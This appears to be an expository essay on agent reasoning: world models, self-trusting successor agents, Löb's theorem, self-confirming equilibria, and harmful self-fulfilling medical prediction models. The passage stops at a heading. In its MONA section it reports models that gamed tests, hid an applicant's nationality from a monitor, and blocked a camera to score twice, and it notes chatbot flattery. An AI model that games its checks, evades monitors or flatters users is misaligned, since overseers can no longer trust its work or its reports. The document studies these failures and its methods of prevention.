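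An agent with a single narrow task may not need a world model. The central bank's rule, for example, contains no information about traders but still keeps the currency within its limits. Richens and colleagues argue that Conant and Ashby's "good regulator theorem" (1970) shows only that a certain kind of controller does not randomize, although people often cite it for the claim that anything able to control a system must be a model of that system. A controller that does not randomize might even take the same action in every state.

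The same paper also proves that an agent doesn't need a world model if it only has to reach its goal at the very next step. Even if such an agent always chooses optimally, nobody can infer anything about the individual probabilities from its choices. So the need for forecasts comes from pursuing goals over several steps.

A verifier could use the theorem to get forecasts it can't make itself. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting a world model from a capable agent and using it to check whether the agent's plans are safe. The guarantee depends on the agent's competence, so the verifier would first have to establish how well the agent performs over a range of goals.

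### Moving the forecast to an overseer

An agent that learns from rewards can find plans that raise its score but are bad for the people who set the task. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking when the plan needs at least two steps. Their remedy changes who predicts a plan's results.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize the sum of its present and future rewards, so the agent may learn to take a step because it makes a later reward easier to get. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) trains the agent to maximize only the reward for the current step. Part of this reward is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, which the overseer must make without seeing what the step leads to.

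In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, had to solve programming problems in two steps. It first wrote tests and earned a reward if they were correct, then wrote a program and earned a reward if the program passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same right answer, so almost any program would pass. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower reward but wrote better programs.

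Two other experiments gave similar results. In one, a language model rewrote loan applications and then decided on them, while a monitor watched for any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the applicant's nationality in the rewritten text and use it in the decision. In the other, a simple simulated agent earned a reward for moving a block, and a camera was supposed to stop it from scoring more than once. The agent learned to obstruct the camera and score twice. Training with MONA prevented both behaviors.

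These rewards resemble the responsive systems discussed earlier, because what the agent does in the first step changes how its second step will be judged. MONA removes the agent's incentive to exploit this response, although the reward still responds. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, unlike an ordinary agent, an agent trained with MONA has no incentive at any step to control later states or rewards.

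MONA still requires prediction, but the overseer does it. The overseer has to judge whether, for example, writing thorough tests now will lead to a better program later, and the agent learns this from the overseer's approval rather than from results. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the overseer could put a lot of effort into these judgments, such as by running prediction markets or entire research projects. They also report that noisy approval can work well, but that multi-step reward hacking could occur again when the approval depended on outcomes.

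An agent that needs an overseer's approval in advance is limited to plans whose value the overseer can foresee. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A human overseer would not have approved it. Rejecting the move would only have done harm, because the rules of Go define exactly what counts as winning. When the reward is only a rough measure of what people want, a surprising move with a high score may instead exploit the measure, and the overseer may not be able to tell whether it does.

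The agent still has an incentive to make each step look better to the overseer than it is. For example, a chatbot may learn to tell users what they want to hear, and Farquhar and colleagues say MONA cannot prevent this. In early 2025 they did not recommend the method for existing systems, because they thought those systems could do only limited harm and the method might make them less capable.

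## Can an agent approve later decisions that it cannot predict?

An agent that designs a successor, or revises itself, has to approve later decisions without knowing what they will be, because the successor will know or compute more than its designer. A central bank has the same problem when it appoints a governor. A rule can limit in advance what the governor may do, but the governor's job is to decide well in situations that nobody has foreseen, and a rule detailed enough to settle all those decisions would make the governor unnecessary.

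### Vinge's principle

The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not predict its exact moves. Anyone who could always predict them could have played as well as Deep Blue. But the programmers knew how it searched possible continuations, so they had good reason to expect moves that would help it win. Yudkowsky (2016) uses this example in *Vingean reflection* to illustrate *Vinge's principle*, named after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. Under this principle, an agent designing another agent usually has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the other agent will do.

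*Vingean reflection* is reasoning about an agent, often a later version of oneself, whose decisions one cannot predict. The designer may refer to the successor's acts only in general statements, such as "whatever move the program plays, its search rated that move highest". Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, want such reasoning to be reliable even if the later versions are far more intelligent than the first. Ordinary thinking also involves it. A chess player who decides to think for another minute doesn't know what the thoughts will be, but expects them to help.

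### Why a proof of safety is not enough

Suppose the designer and the successor reason in the same formal system T. A natural rule for the successor is "take only actions you have proved safe". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out in 2013 that a designer who insists on proof cannot justify relying on this rule.

1. Suppose the successor performs some act a.
2. It follows the rule, so it has found a proof in T that a is safe.
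3. The designer doesn't know which act a is and hasn't seen the proof. To conclude that a is safe, it needs the general principle "if T proves that an act is safe, the act is safe".
4. The designer also reasons in T, so T would have to prove this principle for every act that the successor might perform.
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves "if it is provable that a is safe, then a is safe" only if T also proves that a is safe.

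The designer can therefore justify the rule only for acts that it could have proved safe itself, one at a time, and not for decisions that only the successor can work out. This difficulty would remain even if the designer knew that the successor never made a mistake in a proof, and it also applies when the successor is the designer's later self.

The designer can't simply add the missing principle to T as an axiom. If the axiom covers proofs in the enlarged system, Löb's theorem implies that the enlarged system proves every sentence, including "every act is safe".

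Accepting the principle only for selected claims can also be dangerous. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2025) describes a policy that certifies claims and can reason about its own certificates. It certifies any claim for which it can prove "if I certify this claim, the claim is true". Someone who wants a certificate can therefore look for a risky claim that certification would make true. For example, an investment fund might ask an auditor to certify that it will meet every withdrawal this year. If the certificate attracts enough new money to pay the investors who leave, the claim will come true even if the fund owns nothing of value.

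Alpay and Alakkad's published proof is invalid because it derives the certificate from the truism that whatever is provable is provable. But their conclusion follows directly from Löb's theorem if the policy's certificates obey the usual laws of provability. They recommend requiring that a claim have some justification independent of the policy's own endorsement. In the example, the auditor could ask whether the fund would meet its withdrawals without the certificate.

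### Successors that can prove less

The obvious workaround is to give the successor a weaker system than the designer's. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "whatever T₀ proves is true", T₂ be T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁, and so on. A designer that reasons in T₃ can approve a successor that reasons in T₂, because T₃ contains the principle needed in step 3. That successor can approve one that reasons in T₁, which can approve one that reasons in T₀. The last agent can't approve any successor in this way, not even an exact copy of itself.

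Starting at level 1,000,000 postpones the problem for a million generations, but each generation can prove less than the one before, even though the goal was to build more capable agents. Adding infinite levels above the finite ones doesn't help either, because every descent through them ends after finitely many steps.

Researchers call a design that can approve successors like itself without this loss a *tiling* agent, because it repeats over time like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two endless sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, calls the constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor". He thinks this is probably unavoidable without changing the problem, as his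 own solution, described below, illustrates.

### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Weaver begins with a simpler case, in which a machine may perform an action once it has verified a sentence A. The machine has an assistant that proves theorems in the same system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can then conclude that A is provable, but it cannot infer A from this. It therefore has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it can already conclude that the check will succeed.

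We could let the machine act on "A is provable" as well as on A. This solves the assistant problem, but Weaver shows that it is not enough when the machine may act only if the action is safe on every future day. The machine might prove that for each day n there is a proof of "the action is safe on day n", and still be unable to prove "the action is safe on every day".

The same gap exists in a formal system of arithmetic. Let A(n) be the sentence "the number n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in this system". If n encodes no such proof, a finite calculation confirms this, so A(n) is provable. If n does encode one, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). The system can carry out this argument, so it proves that every A(n) is provable. But if the system is consistent, it cannot prove that every A(n) is true, because that would amount to proving its own consistency.

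Weaver's remedy is a new predicate, "assertible", which applies to a sentence if there is a perfect rational justification for it. The predicate follows these rules, among others:

- If A is true, then A is assertible.
- If A(n) is assertible for every n, then "A(n) for every n" is assertible.
- The system has no axiom that allows it to go from "A is assertible" to A.

The system also drops the law that every sentence is either true or false for sentences that contain the new predicate. With these restrictions, it can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Even the sentence "this sentence is not assertible" causes no contradiction, because the system refutes the sentence but cannot then prove that the sentence is not assertible.

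The machine then follows what Weaver calls the box rule, under which "A is assertible" permits any action that A permits. In the example of the future days, the machine knows that each day's safety claim is provable and therefore assertible. It follows that "the action is safe on every day" is also assertible, so the box rule permits the machine to act.

The drawback is that the machine acts without ever concluding that the action is safe. The rule is trustworthy only if the original system proves no false sentences about numbers, and this assurance has to come from outside the system. If the original system is merely consistent, the rule can fail badly. For example, ordinary arithmetic plus the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" is consistent, but Weaver shows that extending it with his predicate produces a system that proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

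Handing over the power to act is harder than using an assistant, because the designer has to accept every judgment the successor might make. Weaver first suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act or, for a machine that rewrites itself, limiting which parts of its code it may change.

For successors that do act, he has each agent require that its goal be assertible a certain number of times over, as in "it is assertible that it is assertible that the goal will be achieved". Each successor requires one fewer "assertible" than its predecessor. The predecessor can prove only that its successor's conclusion is assertible, which adds back the missing "assertible".

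The sequence of agents never ends because the numbers have no definite values. Weaver calls them κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on. Any finite number of these axioms can hold together. For instance, the first ten hold if κ₁ is 10 and κ₁₁ is 0. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so the whole list is consistent. But no ordinary whole numbers satisfy all the axioms, because repeatedly subtracting one from a whole number eventually gives a number below zero. This is the nonstandard part of the solution, and it is hard to say what an agent that uses such a criterion has established about its successor.

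### Trust without certainty

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to reasoning with probabilities. The theorem concerns proof, and an agent that is 99 per cent confident in its successor's conclusions has not proved them. But the agent still has to assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities, and those sentences can be as paradoxical as sentences about proofs.

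In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a way to do this, called *probabilistic reflection*. If the system gives a sentence a probability strictly between two numbers, it assigns probability 1 to the claim that the sentence's probability lies between them. The system can therefore estimate its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not always exactly. For example, it gives the sentence "the probability of this sentence is below 1/2" a probability of exactly 1/2. It assigns probability 1 to the claim that this probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but only 1/2 to the claim that it is below 1/2. This small uncertainty prevents a contradiction, as the random answers do for a reflective oracle.

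*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes that no real computer could run this system. Knowing one's own probabilities is also not enough for trust. A forecaster can know that it gives rain a 90 per cent chance every morning and still have no reason to think its forecasts are calibrated.

*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors introduced in 2016, comes closer to trust. It treats the probability of a sentence as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. It requires that no easily computed trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. This is weaker than the usual standard of rationality, which is that nobody should be able to offer an agent a set of bets that is sure to lose it money. As Demski and colleagues explain, the usual standard assumes a bookmaker who knows all the logical consequences of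 the agent's beliefs, and an agent with limited computing power cannot match that knowledge.

This leads to a *self-trust property*. Suppose an inductor has not yet calculated a distant digit of π and gives "the digit is 7" a probability of 10 per cent. On the assumption that it will later give the sentence more than 90 per cent, it should now give it at least about 90 per cent. If it regularly failed to do this for such sentences, a trader could profit from the difference between its present and future prices. The inductor can therefore rely on later calculations whose results it cannot predict, as Vinge's principle requires, without lowering its standards from one day to the next.

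This trust is only approximate. Its errors are guaranteed to shrink toward zero in the long run, but not to be small by any particular date. According to Demski and colleagues, the inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so a designer can't rely on the property for its first important decision. The property also concerns beliefs, while the designer wants to approve acts. A successor with excellent beliefs can still act badly if it has the wrong goals or compares its options incorrectly.

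### Agents with no reason to change themselves

Demski and colleagues therefore define one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. A set of properties tiles if earlier versions of an agent trust later ones, even when the earlier versions could remove those properties.

Many agents don't trust their later selves in this sense. In a problem called *counterfactual mugging*, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After heads, paying loses $10 and gains nothing, so causal and evidential reasoners refuse. An agent that foresees this refusal before the toss would therefore want to turn itself into one that pays.

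*Updateless decision theory* tells an agent to choose the act it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation. An agent that follows the theory pays the $10, so it has no reason to change itself beforehand. In one version, the agent picks its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided its payoff depends only on its behavior and not on how it came to behave that way. But this agent works out all its later decisions in advance, so the proof doesn't cover decisions it cannot predict.

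A more realistic version chooses each act separately, but its choices can work against each other. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it presses red at the other press, pressing red is worth $3.50 and pressing green $3. So it presses red, and it would benefit from a modification that made it press green at the other press.

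Demski and colleagues assume that no such conflicts arise and consider a modification that would force a particular act in one later situation. Their proof that the agent does not prefer the modification goes roughly as follows.

1. They assume that making the modification is worth the same as only pretending to make it, if the later self takes the forced act anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of a present act that doesn't modify the agent and a later act.
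3. The agent may not know which later act is best. They assume that it nevertheless expects at least as much from "my later self will take whatever act turns out to be best" as from the best act that it could name.
4. The agent knows that its later self will follow the same decision rule, so the supposition in step 3 adds nothing to what it already believes.
5. The modification is therefore worth no more to the agent than its best act without a modification.

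The agent in this proof trusts later decisions that it cannot predict. But Demski and colleagues admit that step 3 is a strong assumption, because it resembles knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Deep Blue's programmers expected good moves but could not have said how good each one would be. The proof also covers only modifications that change a single later response, and it assumes that the agent can reason about its own probabilities.

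*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unreviewed manuscript, relaxes step 3 by letting the agent underestimate the value of its later choice by up to ε. This error does not grow in the later steps, so no modification looks better by more than ε. If the agent learns from many rounds of the same kind of choice, its average error tends to zero, provided that we make further assumptions about how its choices in different situations are related or require it to explore its options.

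An average error near zero still allows rare large errors, and a single bad modification may be permanent. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn how good permanent modifications are, because it never observes all their consequences in finite time.

### The case for trusting a track record

A skeptic can object that nobody proved that Deep Blue would play well. Its programmers understood its design and watched it play. People likewise trust doctors, calculators and their own future selves based on past performance. On this view, the obstacle affects only agents that refuse to act without proof, and a practical agent can rely on its successor's conclusions even if it cannot prove them.

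Much of this objection is correct. The results on probabilities show that an agent can trust its later beliefs without proof, and even a proof relies on assumptions about hardware and the outside world that only evidence can support. But a track record may not be enough evidence if an agent changes itself many times. Suppose each change has a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving the agent's goals. If failures are independent, the chance that the goals survive 1,000 changes is only about 37 per cent. To keep the total risk of a million changes below 1 per cent, the risk per change would have to be about one in 100 million. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 million independent trials without a failure.

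A designer who judges a successor only by its own record may also choose one that produces poor successors. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, studies programs that improve themselves by editing their own code. Earlier systems of this kind favored the versions that scored best on programming tests, assuming that these would also lead to the best later versions. Wang and colleagues found a mismatch between a version's score and its potential for further improvement.

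These answers show that some modifications need stronger evidence than a track record, but they don't show that every decision needs a proof. One compromise is to require proofs only when an agent changes itself. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that this requirement makes it possible to prove properties even of systems that modify themselves. A fixed checker that reads each proof line by line doesn't need the general principle that Löb's theorem prevents it from proving. The designer then doesn't have to approve unknown changes in advance, but the agent can make only changes it can find proofs for, and it must not be able to alter the checker.

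## Why can a choice that fits all the evidence still fail?

A track record shows the results of the choices an agent made, but not what would have happened if it had chosen differently. An agent can therefore hold a false belief that fits everything it has seen, and keep choosing a worse option because of it.

Suppose a shop sells a product that costs it nothing to supply. At a price of p dollars it sells 12 − 2p crates a week, but the owner believes it sells 8 − p. If she were right, weekly revenue would be p(8 − p), which is highest at $4. She charges $4 and sells four crates, as she expected.

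| Price | Sales she expects | True sales | Revenue she expects | True revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 4 | 4 | $16 | $16 |
| $3 | 5 | 6 | $15 | $18 |

The owner expects to lose $1 a week by charging $3, so she never tries it and never finds out that she would gain $2 a week. The lower price is an *untested option*, one that the agent does not take and so has no data on its results.

### Options that nobody tests

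*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines such situations in general terms. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each player does what is best given his beliefs about the other players. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens, but may be wrong about what the others would do in situations that never arise. A *Nash equilibrium*, the standard solution in game theory, requires players to be right about those situations too. In the example, the customers are the other player, and the owner is wrong only about how they would respond to prices she does not charge.

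More data may not correct a learner that always acts on its best estimate. Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains. I. Finite parameter set*, studied a controller for a system that depends on an unknown parameter with finitely many possible values. The designer gives the controller a rule for each value in advance. At each step, the controller finds the value that makes its observations most likely and follows the rule for that value. Borkar and Varaiya proved that the estimate eventually settles on one value, but that value may be wrong.

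Suppose the owner knows that average demand is either 8 − p or 12 − 2p, that sales vary randomly from week to week, and that her early records favor 8 − p. She charges $4. At that price both formulas predict average sales of four crates, so if the random variation is the same under both, no week's sales can be evidence for one over the other. After a thousand weeks she still favors 8 − p exactly as much as at the start. Economists call this *incomplete learning*. A wrong estimate can last this way only if it predicts the same observations as the truth under the action it leads to, because otherwise the evidence for the truth would keep growing.

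An owner who takes her doubts into account may avoid this failure. If she gives 8 − p a probability of 90 per cent and maximizes her expected revenue, she charges about $3.82. The two formulas predict different sales at that price, so she gradually learns which is right. But doubt is not always enough. Suppose the false formula were 8.5 − p, which predicts the same sales as the true one at $3.50. An owner who gave it a probability of 4/7 would find $3.50 the best price. She would learn nothing by charging it, so she would remain unsure and keep charging it.

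### How common are such traps?

The economist Frank Hahn used a similar idea to explain why prices might stay at almost any level. In his model, firms know their current profit but wrongly expect it to fall if they change their price. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, doubt that this describes real businesses. Firms and their rivals often make small price changes, and inflation constantly changes the real value of a fixed price. Firms should therefore drift toward a more profitable price, at least until no small change would increase profit.

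The owner may learn slowly from small price changes, however. Suppose the shop's weekly sales have a standard deviation of one crate. At $3.90, she expects to sell 4.1 crates a week and the true average is 4.2, so she needs about 400 weeks before the difference is twice the standard error. At $3, the difference is a whole crate, so four weeks are enough. By her own estimates, the small change costs one cent a week and the large one costs a dollar a week, so either trial costs $4 in total, but the larger change gives her the answer a hundred times faster.

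Experiments suggest that untested options matter. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Fudenberg and Levine separate *knowing* losses, which players can recognize from what they have seen, from *unknowing* losses, which they could discover only by trying something else. Responders who reject a stingy offer lose money knowingly. Proposers' unknowing losses were three to five times as large. Subjects usually play only about ten rounds and need several to estimate how often people reject any one offer, so they have little reason to experiment with others.

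Governments may find it even harder to explore alternatives. Fudenberg and Levine simplify a model by Alberto Alesina and George-Marios Angeletos in which a government chooses between high and low redistribution of income. High redistribution is worth 1.5 to the government. Low redistribution would be worth 2 because people would invest more, but the government believes they wouldn't, so it expects only 1. Under high redistribution nobody invests, so differences in income do come from luck, which makes the policy look fair. Reducing redistribution slightly could reveal the mistake, but the effect on output would probably appear late and be mixed with many other influences.

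Patience helps, because a patient agent gains more from what it learns. In *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium*, also from 1993, Levine and Fudenberg show that players who live long and care enough about the future end up behaving approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. Even these players can keep false beliefs about what would happen two or more steps away from normal play, because they rarely get that far.

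People can also easily misjudge when beliefs that fit the evidence are harmless. Levine and Fudenberg had claimed that a self-confirming equilibrium always has the same outcome as a Nash equilibrium under certain conditions, including one they called consistency. Kamada disproved this with a counterexample in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (2010).

### Regularities that break when someone uses them

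The shop owner's false belief keeps her from trying something good, but a false belief can also lead an agent to try something bad. Lucas criticized policies of this kind, in which a government relies on a statistical pattern that its own policy helped to produce. Fudenberg and Levine illustrate this with a peasant and a ruler.

The peasant can eat his seed corn, which is worth 1 to him, or plant it and harvest 4. The ruler then takes 1 unit as a low tax or all 4 as a high tax. She has committed to charging the high tax only in wartime. War breaks out half the time, after planting. A peasant who plants keeps 3 in peace and nothing in war, an average of 1.5, so he plants. The ruler collects 2.5 on average.

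An econometrician studies the records and correctly finds that the low tax brings in 1 and the high tax brings in 4. He recommends the high tax every year. When the peasant learns of the new policy, he eats his corn instead of planting it, and revenue falls to zero. The records came from years in which the peasant planted because he expected the tax to be low half the time, and under the new policy he no longer expects that.

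After a mistaken reform, the ruler can at least see that revenue has collapsed and go back to the old policy. A mistaken refusal to reform produces no evidence against it, and Fudenberg and Levine consider this the main difference between the two kinds of error.

The economists Thomas Sargent, Noah Williams and Tao Zha studied a case that combines them. The *Phillips curve* is a statistical pattern in which unemployment is low when inflation is high. A government that reads it as a stable trade-off will accept inflation to keep people in work. In Fudenberg and Levine's simplified version, a policy-maker gets 2 points for low unemployment and 1 for low inflation. Unemployment will be low whatever it does, but it believes that low inflation would cause high unemployment. It therefore expects 2 points from high inflation and 1 from low inflation, and chooses high inflation. Unemployment is low,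 as predicted, and the policy-maker never discovers that it could have had 3. (Fudenberg and Levine say that it gets 1, but the payoffs they list add up to 2.)

Fudenberg and Levine report that Sargent, Williams and Zha do not think a permanent misreading of this kind explains American history, because it cannot account for the accelerating inflation of the 1970s or the sharp fall in the 1980s. In their fuller model, the government revises its estimate of the Phillips curve as data arrive, so it can misread the curve for a time and later correct itself. They argue that this explains many details of monetary policy in both decades. The case is therefore better evidence that a misreading can do harm for years than that it can last forever.

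To compare the losses from the two errors, Fudenberg and Levine simulated an agent that has a familiar policy worth 0 and a new one that yields +1 when it succeeds and −1 when it fails. The table gives the share of time in which the agent uses the better policy, with early periods counting more. An impatient agent values the next period half as much as the present one, and a patient agent values it 90 per cent as much.

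| True average payoff of new policy | Agent's first estimate | Impatient agent | Patient agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | +0.2 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.51 |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Agents that are too optimistic about the new policy always try it and eventually give it up. Agents that are too pessimistic may never try it, even when they are fairly patient and have the most to gain, as in the last row. But a pessimistic agent that is patient enough to experiment can do better than the optimistic one, because it experiments by using the better policy.

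### Decisions that change the measure of success

A decision can also change the data used to judge it, so that a harmful decision looks like a success. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical center that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment relieves symptoms but has side effects, and experts advise using it less. The center decides to give it only to the patients with the longest expected survival. Researchers use the center's records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor grows. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy.

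Fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. The center now treats patients with slow-growing tumors, who do not benefit, and withholds treatment from patients with fast-growing tumors, who do. The untreated patients die even sooner than before, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart, so the model appears to perform well.

The usual measure of this is *discrimination*, a model's ability to give higher forecasts to patients who have the outcome than to those who do not. Researchers often measure it by the AUC. Here this is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses scores 0.5. Suppose the center has 100 patients of each kind, with these survival rates:

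| | Slow-growing tumors | Fast-growing tumors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast | 60% | 40% | |
| Survival when everyone gets radiotherapy | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Survival when the model decides | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUC goes up.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when this happens. They consider two groups of patients and an old policy that treated either everyone or no one. The new policy treats a patient only if the predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, and the group sizes do not change. They call a model *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises once it guides treatment. They prove that a model is self-fulfilling if treatment makes the outcome at least as likely in both groups, and is not if treatment makes the outcome less likely in both. When the outcome is desirable, the model is harmful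 if a group that treatment helps is no longer treated under the new policy, or if a group that treatment hurts is now treated. Neither result depends on how accurate the model was on the old records.

Only one group's treatment changes, so the AUC rises if that change moves the two groups' outcomes further apart and falls if it brings them closer. Whether a rise or a fall is good depends on what the model predicts and what doctors did before.

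| Predicted outcome | Old policy | If the AUC rises, the model was | If the AUC falls, the model was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable, such as survival | Treat everyone | harmful | beneficial |
| Desirable, such as survival | Treat no one | beneficial | harmful |
| Undesirable, such as a heart attack | Treat everyone | beneficial | harmful |
| Undesirable, such as a heart attack | Treat no one | harmful | beneficial |

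The last row includes a common case in which a model helps patients and its score falls. Suppose a model sorts patients into two groups of equal size, and without a preventive drug, 40 per cent of the high-risk group and 10 per cent of the low-risk group have heart attacks. If doctors give the drug to the high-risk group and it halves that group's rate, the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. If the hospital then withdrew the model because of its lower score, high-risk patients would stop getting the drug and their heart attack rate would return to 40 per cent.

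Van Amsterdam and colleagues also calculated what would happen under a wide range of assumptions, listed in their 2023 preprint, including treatments that multiply the odds of the outcome by anything from 0.4 to 2.5. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even without extreme treatment effects or large differences in effect between the groups. They remained when the calculation included only treatments that help on average, as approved treatments usually do, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The calculations used no patient data, so they do not show how many hospitals have this problem.

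### Why steady calibration is a bad sign

A hospital could check calibration instead. In the example, this would reveal that something had changed, since the model predicted 40 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 20 per cent survived. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that passes this check both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to any group's outcomes.

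1. The model is calibrated on the old records, so its forecast for each group equals that group's outcome rate under the old treatment.
2. If it is also calibrated after deployment, the same forecast equals the group's outcome rate under the new treatment.
3. The two rates are therefore equal, so for each group, either the treatment did not change or it had no effect.

The proof assumes that no two groups have the same forecast. Suppose two equally large groups both had a survival forecast of 40 per cent, and the new policy raised survival to 50 per cent in one and lowered it to 30 per cent in the other. The forecasts would remain calibrated even though the policy had changed outcomes in both groups. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such cases to later work.

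If nothing else has changed, the gap between forecast and outcome measures what the policy did to each group, and in the example it shows a loss of 20 percentage points. People usually respond to such a gap by updating the model, which would remove this evidence. A model refitted to the new records would forecast 60 and 20 per cent, and doctors would make the same treatment decisions as before. The model would be calibrated and performatively stable, with the higher AUC, but the same patients would still miss out on a useful treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that American and European regulators also focus on monitoring predictive performance, which would not reveal the harm.

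Leaving an option untested can make the problem worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that decides who may get a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model excludes patients whose chance of survival is below 10 per cent, such as some who have had a stem-cell transplant. Without the machine, their chance of survival may fall further. If the technology later improves enough to help them, nobody will notice, because nobody in that group gets it.

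### What a fulfilled forecast is evidence for

People usually count a correct forecast in favor of the theory behind it. How much it should count depends on how probable the outcome was if the theory is true compared with if it is false. When the forecast affects the outcome, both probabilities have to include that effect.

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is equally likely to be treatable or beyond treatment. With treatment, a treatable patient has a 40 per cent chance of dying, and one beyond treatment will certainly die. If the patient dies despite treatment, the probability that he was beyond treatment rises from 50 to 71 per cent. But if the doctor forecasts death and withdraws treatment, a treatable patient also dies, say 95 per cent of the time. A death then raises the probability only to 51 per cent, so even though the forecast came true, the doctor has learned almost nothing about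 whether withdrawing treatment was right.

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prophecy *transformative* if it changes the outcome to match the prediction, and *operative* if it changes only how the outcome comes about. If treatment could not have helped the patient, the doctor's forecast was only operative and did the patient no harm, but it still prevented the doctor from finding out whether treatment would have worked.

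A correct forecast can even count against the theory behind it. Suppose a traffic service believes that road A will be jammed tomorrow if nobody warns drivers, and that drivers act on warnings. It announces that A will be jammed. If the service's theory is right, most drivers will avoid A, and the chance of a jam is 20 per cent. If drivers ignore warnings, the chance is 80 per cent. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely and then saw a jam should lower the probability of the service's theory from 50 to 20 per cent, although the forecast was correct.

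A forecast can turn out false and still support the theory behind it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospitals that predict which patients will soon have to return. A patient forecast to be at high risk gets extra care after discharge and stays well. If the theory was that such patients need this care and benefit from it, the failed forecast is what we should expect. And if an event's probability always equals the forecast, whatever the forecast is, then a correct forecast is not evidence for the theory behind it.

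One proposal for programs that learn from the results of their own predictions is to give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests doing this for forecasts that treatment is pointless, and looking for patients who were treated despite a poor forecast. Those patients are the informative ones, but they may not be typical, since doctors may have kept treating them because they looked stronger in ways that the records do not show.

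### Bad luck, poor reasoning and missing evidence

Someone who accepts a good bet and loses has had bad luck. She estimated the odds correctly, and she will come out ahead if she keeps accepting such bets. The shop owner's loss is not bad luck. Each week she repeats her choice, she makes $2 less than she would at the best price.

Poor reasoning is also different, because a verifier can find it by checking the same evidence again. The owner's arithmetic is correct, and $4 is the best price if demand is 8 − p. She lacks evidence, whereas the buyer who accepts the adversarial offer already knows the odds are against him. Neither rechecking the old records nor collecting more of the same kind would settle which price is best, so she needs sales at another price.

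This does not excuse her completely. Every demand line 4 + b(4 − p) predicts sales of four crates at $4, whatever its slope b. The best price for such a line is 2 + 2/b, which is $6 if b is 1/2, $4 if b is 1 and $3 if b is 2. Her records support all these lines equally, so her confidence that b = 1 must come from somewhere else, and a verifier may ask where. If she has no answer, she has mistaken the absence of contrary evidence for support. But if she knows the slope is a guess and has worked out that a trial would cost more than it could gain her, keeping the price at $4 is reasonable even though it is not the best price.

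The medical center's forecasts were accurate and its records were sound, but neither showed how long patients would live without radiotherapy, which the decision depended on. A verifier who checked only whether the model fitted the data would have missed this.

### Trials of the policy itself

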